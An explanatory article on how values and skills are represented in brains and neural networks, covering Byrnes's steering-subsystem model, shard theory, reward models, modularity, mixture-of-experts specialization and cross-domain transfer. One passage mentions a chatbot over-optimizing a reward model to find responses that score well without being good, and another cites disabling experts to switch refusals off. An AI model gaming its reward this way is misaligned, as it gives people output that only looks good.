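In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone applies the model to a harder case. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and much of the shame would come from his steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist or of admiration.

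A Thought Assessor could link learned concepts to innate reactions. Suppose a scornful face triggers an innate unpleasant reaction in a small child. A Thought Assessor that predicts this reaction would learn which situations come before it, such as breaking a cup while a parent is watching. As the child acquires more concepts, the Thought Assessor can use those too, until eventually the thought "she saw me get it wrong" is enough to trigger the reaction. The steering subsystem still has no concept of a scientist and receives only a prediction that something unpleasant is about to happen.

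### Evidence for the model

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but he lists several findings that fit it. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution built detailed rules into these regions and left the cortex to learn. But the regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway.

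Experiments on particular drives give more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found that a different set of hypothalamic neurons helps control mating. At least in mice, some social drives seem to come from a small part of the brain.

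Songbirds provide evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes out closer to the memorized song or further from it, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Byrnes's theory needs rewards that depend on learning in a similar way, though a remembered tune is much simpler than a concept such as friendship.

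The theory also requires many training signals instead of one all-purpose reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns associations. Byrnes thinks the mushroom body and the human cortex share an evolutionary origin. But the last common ancestor of flies and humans lived about 700 million years ago, so the fly's wiring is only weak evidence about ours.

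According to Marblestone, Byrnes has not fully worked out how the Thought Assessors fit known anatomy or how particular circuits produce particular social instincts. He thinks testing these ideas would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. The starting assumption, that the cortex learns from scratch, is also controversial. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker, would deny it.

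### A separate source does not make values separate

If Byrnes is right, human values come from a separate part of the brain, the steering subsystem, but most of them are not located there. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus, contains what he calls innate drives, which make some things rewarding or unpleasant without any learning. Wanting to get out of debt also requires concepts that only the learning subsystem has. Byrnes thinks that even the most idealistic desires ultimately come from innate drives. A person on hunger strike for freedom wants to eat because of hunger and wants freedom, less directly, because of social instincts, but the idea of freedom is not in the hypothalamus.

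Another of Byrnes's examples shows how closely a learned value can be tied to knowledge. Some pattern of neurons in the cortex represents kittens shivering in cold rain, and helps a person recognize such a scene and work out what will happen to the kittens. A Thought Assessor may also have learned that activity in these neurons predicts tears. Destroying the neurons would remove both the pity and the ability to think about the kittens. Cutting only their connection to the Thought Assessor might remove the pity and spare the knowledge. In this model, then, values may be partly separable from knowledge, although a general value such as compassion could depend on a huge number of connections.

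A change in a drive sometimes changes a learned response immediately. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported on rats that had learned to avoid a lever because a squirt of intensely salty water followed its appearance. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had ever tasted salt while craving it. In Byrnes's terms, the lever still predicted salt, but the steering subsystem now rated salt as good. A value such as justice would probably respond less predictably to a change in a drive, because it depends on several drives and on years of learning.

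In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes a philosophical version of this issue, the "puzzle of reward". Reward in people must be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, yet it should also be what they are ultimately trying to achieve. De Font Reaulx assigns these two roles to different things. Reward signals provide evidence about some more basic quantity, which the mind represents and aims at. On this account too, someone could identify the brain's reward signals without learning what the person ultimately wants.

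### What genes can specify

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued for a similar conclusion in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), which grew partly out of discussions with his colleague Quintin Pope. He began with the example of developers who want an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but the developers can't write code to locate it before training, because they don't know where it will form.

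Turner thinks genes are in the same position with a concept such as death. They can specify a reaction to a simple visual pattern, because retinal cells are in a predictable place, but not a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes her afraid. He says genes also cannot detect a person's belief that someone is scamming her. If he is right, an innate cheat detector would have to rely on simpler cues or use a learned concept of cheating.

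The argument would fail if concepts formed in predictable places. Turner considered this but argued that people blind from birth have very differently organized brains, yet still care about others. But blind people's responses to faces appear in the usual region, so their brains may be less different than he assumed. Another reader suggested that genes could identify a concept by what activates it, wherever it forms. For example, genes could encode a few crude images of trees, and the brain could find the neuron that responds to them most strongly.

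A reviewer of the essay proposed that the body provides the connection. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off innate fear reactions, and the cortex has learned to predict those reactions, which ties its concept of danger to much older circuits. Turner replied that he knew of no convincing evidence that this gives genes access to abstract concepts. The proposal is close to Byrnes's Thought Assessors, and it shows that Turner's argument is limited to innate circuits that detect a concept at a fixed location and doesn't rule out indirect links formed through learning.

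In August 2022, Turner estimated a 3 percent chance that genes can access several of the mental events that interested him. He raised his estimate to 30 percent in October 2024, after researchers developed a training method that can confine some of what a network learns to a chosen part of it.

In *shard theory*, Turner and Pope's wider account of human values, a person's values are many learned tendencies that grew out of simple innate rewards and are each activated by certain situations. One tendency might respond to a crying child and another to an unpaid debt, with no overall ranking stored anywhere. On this account, people are more like Agent B than Agent A.

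*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory with evidence from behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. But genes could affect values by altering drives. For example, a gene that made company more rewarding could lead people to value friendship more, without specifying what a friend is. A commenter on the essay estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. These are guesses, which the commenter supports by noting that people have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons.

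### Reward functions in AI

AI developers can read an AI's equivalent of a steering subsystem, because they write it. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is code, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high scores more likely. For DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, the reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Byrnes points out that the trained program's judgments about which positions are good are far more complicated than this, and that training with the signs reversed would have produced entirely different judgments.

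A trained system need not contain its reward function. Suppose developers had produced Agent B by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. If they then deleted the reward function, or changed it to reward reaching the water, Agent B would keep following its stored instructions until they trained it again. The same reward could also have produced Agent A, so although the reward function would be equally easy to find in both cases, developers could not tell from it which kind of agent they had built.

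In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. A robot that earns reward for picking up trash may develop routines for recognizing trash, going to it and putting it away, without wanting the reward itself. Some readers replied that a more capable system is likely to learn a goal very close to the reward, because such a goal would have worked well throughout training, and that many systems learn to estimate expected reward by design. Either outcome seems possible, so developers who know the reward function still have to find out what the system pursues.

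Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. Its source code would have a "reward function slot", which its developers could fill with anything but could not leave empty, because a system that gets no reward has no reason to prefer one action to another. His example is MuZero, another DeepMind game program, which would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero. Unless developers deliberately copy human social instincts, he expects them to install drives that no person has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He cites intelligent sociopaths as evidence that a mind can be highly capable without the usual social instincts.

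A brain-like AI would keep learning after its release, so its reward function would continue to shape it. For this reason, Byrnes disagrees with Cannell, who wanted to train AIs by raising them in carefully designed worlds. Byrnes thinks developers should mostly disregard an AI's "childhood", because the AI will eventually adopt whatever habits suit its reward function and the real world. He also doubts that developers could keep up with these changes by inspecting the system.

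Byrnes considers language models a profoundly different class of algorithm from brain-like systems, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he warns against drawing conclusions about one class from the other. Marblestone agrees that if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. The two classes overlap somewhat, since developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a reward function doesn't change its values during a conversation.

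### Small reward models on top of large networks

Developers often train chatbots using a reward function that is itself a neural network, called a *reward model*. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes how they make one. They collect perhaps 100,000 human judgments about which of two responses is better, and train a network to predict them. They usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last component so that it produces a score instead of text. The scores then guide the chatbot's training.

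Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and AI, argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that this is good news. The added component can be as small as a single layer, and it works well even though developers have put little effort into training it. Millidge concludes that language models learn about human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about them so much. He also thinks that judging outcomes is generally easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. He therefore expects an AI's understanding of human values to keep pace with its other abilities.

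The argument is convincing about knowledge. A single added layer could not score responses well unless the network beneath it already represented much of what people care about. The layer is therefore not a self-contained store of values, since what its weights mean depends on that network. Someone who read only the layer's weights would have the same problem as someone who read only the table of Agent A's twin.

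Knowing what people value is also different from valuing it, as Koenigs's patients suggest. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how training instills values in an agent. He also warns that a chatbot trained too hard to maximize its score from a reward model may find responses that score well without being good.

Developers can also do without a separate reward model. In *direct preference optimization*, they train the chatbot directly on people's choices between responses. Researchers can then calculate an implicit reward from how much training raised or lowered the probability of each response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* found that this implicit reward fit the training data but was worse than separate reward models at predicting which responses people would prefer in new settings. A separate reward model may therefore score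 unfamiliar cases more accurately, but developers normally leave it out of the chatbot that people use, which has only the weights that the reward model's scores helped to shape.

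## Do trained neural networks divide themselves into specialized parts?

Training adjusts a chatbot's weights without assigning them particular functions, so a value has its own part of the network only if the network happens to organize itself that way. Experience can produce specialized regions in the brain, such as the one for reading. Researchers look for similar parts in artificial networks by examining how the units connect or by ablating some of them.

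### Measuring modularity

Many studies of connections use a score called Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It takes a proposed division of a network into groups, and compares the share of connections that lie inside the groups with the share that random wiring would put there. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) gives it in a form that is easy to work out by hand:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

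L is the number of connections in the whole network, and l is the number inside one group. d is the total from adding up the number of connections each unit in the group has. The sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose six units form two triangles joined by a single connection. The network has seven connections, three of them inside each triangle. In each triangle, two units have two connections and one has three, so d is 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. Without the joining connection, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two groups. Moving one of the joined units into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six units in one group gives 0.

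Q describes a division, so researchers score a network by looking for the division with the highest Q. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that the exact answer is so hard to compute that researchers use an approximation. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) warns that comparing different networks is risky, because the highest possible score also depends on the size of the network and the number of groups.

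Q is also hard to apply to neural networks, because each unit in a layer usually connects to every unit in the next. If all six units in the example connected to one another, the two groups of three would score −0.1, and no division would score above 0. Researchers can instead weight the connections by strength, but two strong connections may cancel out, so groups that look closely linked may pass almost no signal to each other. Q also puts each unit in exactly one group, even if the unit contributes to two.

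A high Q doesn't guarantee that the groups do different jobs. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two groups of 25 units, with dense connections within each group, and varied the number of connections between them. Each group received one handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on that digit and on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the groups needed to exchange very little information. With 10 percent of the possible connections between groups in place, Q is 0.41. But probing and ablation showed that specialization was weak at such levels and rose sharply only when the groups were almost completely separate.

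In the same experiments, the groups specialized more when the two digits varied independently than when one digit was a good predictor of the other. When both groups received both digits as input, they divided the work mainly if each group was too small to recognize two digits by itself.

### What makes a network modular

Biologists have asked a similar question about evolution. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated mutation and selection to evolve tiny networks that detected patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. When the goal was always to detect patterns on both sides, the networks did not divide into modules. When the goal kept switching between detecting patterns on both sides and detecting a pattern on at least one side, the networks developed a module for each side and a small part that combined the results. Only the small part then had to change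 at each switch. A group that tried to repeat this in 2022, with some changes to the procedure, got networks without clear modules under both conditions, so the effect may be fragile.

In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and penalized networks for each connection. Modules for the two sides appeared anyway. When the researchers changed the goal once, these networks adapted faster than networks evolved without the penalty. Modules may therefore first arise because connections carry a penalty, and prove useful later when the goal changes.

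Training doesn't normally penalize language models for their connections. But the subject of their training text keeps changing while the grammar and much of the vocabulary stay the same, which is a little like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Kashtan and Alon's 2005 result may explain why training on several tasks promotes modules in larger networks.

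*Superposition*, a term that Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, works against tidy modules. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Suppose a network has two units and must represent three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0), which reads as 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the other two. The network can treat −0.5 as "absent". If the first two features are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as only about 0.5 instead of 1.

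The overlap therefore does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. A network can save space by putting tax law and bird anatomy on the same units, but two features that often appear in the same sentence are better kept apart. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of giving each topic its own region. Ablating one unit in such a network could damage several unrelated abilities, even if each ability has a distinct direction.

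### Faces and objects

Early tests on artificial networks gave mixed results. In 2020, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained filters to find which weights a network needed for each part of a task. The networks tended to use different weights for different operations, but also to learn the same operation twice when it came up in two places, instead of reusing one module as an engineer would. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated networks' weights as a graph and found that many trained networks fell into clusters more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled.

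The best-known case of spontaneous specialization comes from vision. In 2022, Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported training a network to recognize both faces and objects. Ablating the units that mattered most for faces mainly harmed face recognition, and the same was true for objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages were shared and only the final ones were dedicated to faces. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher said. Networks that learned food or cars alongside other objects showed less separation, according to a talk abstract on World Wide, a site for scientific seminars. People have names for food and cars too, so the network seems to have separated faces from objects because the two tasks needed different processing, not because people name them as categories.

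Naming a unit after the images it responds to most strongly can still leave out much of what it does. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network with units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Ablating the face units impaired recognition of several dog breeds, and also of seat belts and cradles, which tend to appear in pictures with people. Ablating the word units impaired recognition of insects and padlocks.

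### Language and reasoning

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied Fedorenko's method of finding language areas in the brain to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1 percent of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the made-up words. In ten of the models, they set those units to zero. One model then continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

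They had less success with reasoning. Tests adapted from brain research found units specialized for demanding problems in only three of ten models, and units specialized for understanding other people's beliefs in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, so larger ones might have differed. The comparison with the brain is also limited, because a person with severe language damage can still solve a logic puzzle, while a language model that can't read its input can't do anything else either.

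Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a clearer division in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They compared 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A different human brain network supports each group, although nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks.

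For each task, the team wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron (a unit inside an MLP) by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how much each extra unit of activity favors the right answer. For example, a difference of 2 and an effect of 0.5 per unit give a score of 1.

The top 0.1 percent of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 percent on average when the tasks came from the same group, and by 3.0 percent when they came from different groups. When the team replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with activity from the alternative problem, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same group and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other groups. A clustering algorithm given no information about the four groups nearly recovered them from the overlaps.

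This is good evidence of specialization, but the parts are far from self-contained. Even for two tasks in the same group, most of the top neurons differed. Disabling the top neurons for a social task reduced accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 percent. Language neurons also appeared in early layers, but the neurons for all four groups lay side by side in the middle and late layers, so nobody could remove social reasoning by deleting a layer.

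Tasks in the same group also share vocabulary, which might produce the same overlaps. Han and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a much smaller model released in 2019, represents word meanings but separated only language from everything else. This is weak evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and a model that is guessing may have no reasoning circuits. The team's direct checks, which controlled for prompt similarity, are better evidence that the neurons reflect kinds of processing.

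The two studies seem to disagree about language because they looked for different things, and what counts as the "language part" of a model depends on the contrast researchers use to find it. AlKhamissi and colleagues' ablations left models producing incoherent text, while disabling Han and colleagues' language neurons reduced accuracy on other kinds of tasks by less than 0.5 percent. Units that respond more to sentences than to nonsense may be necessary for reading at all, whereas neurons that distinguish "the key is" from "the keys are" handle particular points of grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that several kinds of grammatical agreement share units.

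The boundaries between faculties are also blurred. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports ablations in 20 models which suggest that the models use some of the same units to reason about other people's beliefs and to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The second skill could reasonably count as either social or linguistic.

Han and colleagues doubt that saving energy explains the specialization, because training doesn't penalize a language model for active neurons. They suggest that specialization prevents interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require a model to parse sentences, guess at motives and work out a bullet's path at once, and these calculations could corrupt one another if they shared neurons. Separate neurons would also let the model improve at one kind of reasoning without damaging another.

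### What experts specialize in

Many recent language models have divisions built in. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer replaces its single MLP with several smaller ones, called experts. A router scores every expert for each word, and only the few with the highest scores process that word. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE uses 8 of 64. Using only a few experts per word reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

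Despite their name, few experts seem to specialize in a subject such as medicine or law, and developers don't normally assign them one. *MoE Lens* (2026) found that in the model DeepSeekMoE, only a small number of experts handled any subject much more often than chance. Experts specialize somewhat more by language, at least in some models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English and found that 56 percent of experts in one model favored one of the two languages, while 94 of 128 experts in another showed no clear preference.

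Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it affected the model most strongly and had an AI model describe the expert's role. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another handles chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and an expert in a different model handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. When a second AI used these descriptions to judge whether new passages fit an expert, most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

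Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that such descriptions leave out most of what an expert does. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 clusters, compared with 16.6 for features chosen at random, so experts are only slightly more coherent than chance. For example, one expert responded to herbs and spices, but also to a type of instruction in the C programming language.

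The difference comes partly from how the two teams tested their descriptions. The passages that activate an expert most strongly may be examples of only its main job. Herbst and colleagues also used equal numbers of passages that did and did not involve the expert, so a judge who always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 passages that did and 85 that did not, which is closer to how often a model uses each expert, and the same judge would score 0.26. On this harder test, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. A method that lists an expert's several jobs scored 0.49, which still leaves a lot unexplained.

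Herbst and colleagues have good evidence that a single unit inside an expert stands for a single concept more often than a unit in an ordinary model does, especially in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. An expert that handles a mix of subjects could still have one unit just for spices and another just for C.

The router's arithmetic explains some of the odd combinations. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the router multiplies a word's list of numbers by fixed weights, so words with similar lists must get similar scores. Words with different lists can still go to the same experts. Routing therefore mostly follows distinctions that the rest of the model has already made. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text and in computer code. The experts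 differed more in later layers, because by then the word's list of numbers reflected its context.

Training methods also affect how mixed the experts are. Developers often penalize a router for using some experts much more than others, since it might otherwise send almost everything to a few. Lasy and colleagues note that if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes words on the same subject towards different experts.

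Removing experts can still have selective effects. Lasy and colleagues cite one study that deleted half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, and another that switched refusals of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a small set of experts. These results show that certain experts contribute to a behavior, but those experts may also serve many other functions.

### Tasks, topics and surface features

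When neural networks specialize without being designed to, they divide more by kind of processing than by topic. Large models use partly different neurons for grammar, arithmetic and judging what people feel, while a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model may process text about both cooking and programming. Specialization by surface features, such as the form of a word, is strongest in early layers.

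Interference could explain both patterns. A model often uses grammar and social reasoning on the same sentence, so it helps to keep them apart. It rarely uses knowledge of spices and knowledge of C programming at the same time, so these can share parts of the network with little interference.

If that is right, there is some reason to expect a model to represent a value such as honesty separately from other features, because honesty can matter in a conversation about almost anything. A distinct direction would be enough for this, without dedicated units.

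## How far do skills learned in one domain carry over to others in AI?

Ablation shows which parts a network uses for tasks it has already learned. Researchers can also look for shared machinery by training a model in one domain and testing it in others, as psychologists do with people in brain-training studies. Training on mathematics should also make the model better at law and planning if it relies on general machinery that improves with practice, but should improve only its mathematics if each domain has its own module.

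Experiments on skill transfer are easier to control in AI than in people, because researchers can copy a model, train each copy on different material and give all the copies the same tests.

### Code and mathematics in pretraining

Developers include computer code in pretraining partly because it seems to improve reasoning in general. Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall performance when code made up about a quarter of the training text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by pretraining models on about 10 trillion words and word fragments from seven kinds of source. They then trained other models with the standalone programs replaced by more of everything else.

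Models trained on computer programs were better at programming but scored 14 percent lower on mathematics. In a similar comparison, training on mathematical text improved competitive programming by up to 37 percent but worsened reasoning about code by up to 17 percent.

The total amount of training stayed the same, so the model trained without programs was trained on more mathematics, and these losses need not mean that one skill damaged another. The training data for both versions also included pages that mix code with explanation, and Zhao and colleagues think such pages account for much of the benefit that others had credited to code. If they are right, training on worked reasoning helps across subjects, while training on programs alone mostly improves programming.

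### Two ways to train a finished model

Later training allows a cleaner test of whether skills carry over, because every copy of the model starts with the same knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of the open model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with supervised fine-tuning. The copies differed much more outside mathematics. On a coding test, the score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9 with supervised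 fine-tuning. On four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with supervised fine-tuning.

Findings like these gave rise to the slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", where RL is reinforcement learning and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the comparison is unfair, because their reinforcement learning produced eight solutions to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually shows the model only one. When they trained a smaller model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its average score on twelve tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one solution per problem did worse, but it did about as well with about 138,000 solutions, as many as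 reinforcement learning had used. It did better still when 90 percent of the solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had already improved and 10 percent from a larger model.

So the choice of method seems to matter less than the slogan suggests, although the best supervised data still depended on doing reinforcement learning first. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. The fall from 45.7 to 21.1 is a loss of old abilities, so it gives little information about whether mathematical skill can carry over to other domains.

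### Skills that stay where they were learned

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less carry-over. It compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, with eight models getting worse in their own domain and one gaining 24 points outside its own.

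Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems: one on mathematics, one on coding, and one on knowledge-heavy questions from many subjects. Training on mathematics also improved coding, but neither mathematics nor coding training helped with a group of questions that included law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge-heavy questions, which would be surprising whether the model relied on general machinery or separate modules.

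Training in one domain improves performance in some other domains but hardly helps in others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other domains. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables mainly after training on those same tasks. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97 percent on a logic test after training on logic, but mostly stayed at around 30 percent after training in other domains.

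Skills carry over most between similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six social tasks and found the most carryover between two kinds of price haggling. Training on one raised the score on the other from 0.17 to 0.49. But training on a calendar task made the model worse at haggling and at job interviews.

Training on harder problems in one domain can also weaken skills in another. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with a more difficult selection, accuracy on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but accuracy on simple coding tasks fell from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. Such conflicts are not inevitable. A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each as models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Even a mixture that helps overall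 can hurt performance on some problems within a subject. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), adding other domains to mathematics training helped on 16 of 30 competition problems and hurt on 11.

Han and colleagues found that the neurons used for arithmetic, logic and code partly overlap. This overlap may help explain why training on mathematics or coding can improve performance on the other, but it is small enough that training on arithmetic could easily miss most of what is needed to solve a logic puzzle.

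### Knowledge, procedure or style

When training on mathematics improves performance on another task, the two tasks must share something, but it may be as superficial as a way of writing down answers. Hou and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and three of the twelve tests accounted for about four fifths of the average gain. The original model had scored very low on all three. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, it scored 9.2 percent, when guessing would score about 10 percent because questions have up to ten options. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions lowered it to 1.1 percent.

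A model that knew nothing could beat 1.1 percent by guessing. These scores probably depend heavily on whether the model finishes with an answer in the format required for grading. On two other tests, where the original model scored 40.1 and 34.7 percent, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 and 0.1 points.

To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its scores stopped rising, and repeated the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better from the start. The same domains benefited, so answer format is unlikely to explain all of the carry-over.

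A model might also learn a general procedure, such as checking its work. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So". A model that writes "But" more often may be catching its own mistakes, which would help in almost any subject, or its writing style may simply have changed.

Hou and colleagues have better evidence that procedures carry over. They had an AI model label the methods in the training solutions and counted 138, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often and solved more problems with them outside mathematics. But training a procedure directly does not always make it carry over. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes models trained to revise a conclusion when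 someone withdraws the evidence for it. The models improved in the domain they practiced, but gains elsewhere depended on the model and the pair of domains.

Cheng and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on what models learn in pretraining. Pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science than material like their logic and table problems. Reinforcement learning in one domain may therefore help a model use what it already knows about another, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. In Samuels's library model, this training makes the reader better at finding books that are already on the shelves.

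Each explanation involves something shared across domains, but only a shared procedure would clearly count as general reasoning machinery. The experiments do not show how much of the carry-over each one explains. Limited carry-over does not rule out general machinery either, because a capable general reasoner could still fail at law for lack of legal knowledge.

### One factor behind many scores

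Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor, meaning one number per model that predicts its scores on all the tests, accounted for 75 percent of the variation. The share was 79 percent in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which examined economic benchmarks. It was almost 70 percent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although up to three factors there were stronger than random data would produce.

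A single factor could explain models' scores across domains even if the models had no shared machinery, so finding one doesn't show that they have one general ability. Suppose a company builds each of its AIs from two unconnected networks, one for mathematics and one for law. It sells small, medium and large versions, and the larger versions have larger networks of both kinds. They score 30, 50 and 70 in mathematics and 25, 45 and 65 in law. One factor explains all of the variation in these scores, even though nothing an AI learns about mathematics can reach its network for law.

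AI models differ in size and amount of training data far more than people who take intelligence tests differ in brain size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore predicts that the largest factor will be a proxy for model size unless researchers account for size separately. The benchmarks may also overlap, and the analysis of 156 models itself includes a warning that many of them measure the same thing.

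Training experiments are more informative here because they change one model without changing its size. In *CARE-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small model's mathematics average from 53.5 to 61.7, while its averages for chat and instruction following each fell by about one point. If all three relied on a single ability and mathematics training had improved it, the other two averages should have risen as well.

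### General models doing specialists' work

A general-purpose model can now do some work that until recently required specialized systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that GPT-6 models had designed proteins using only reasoning and code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target.

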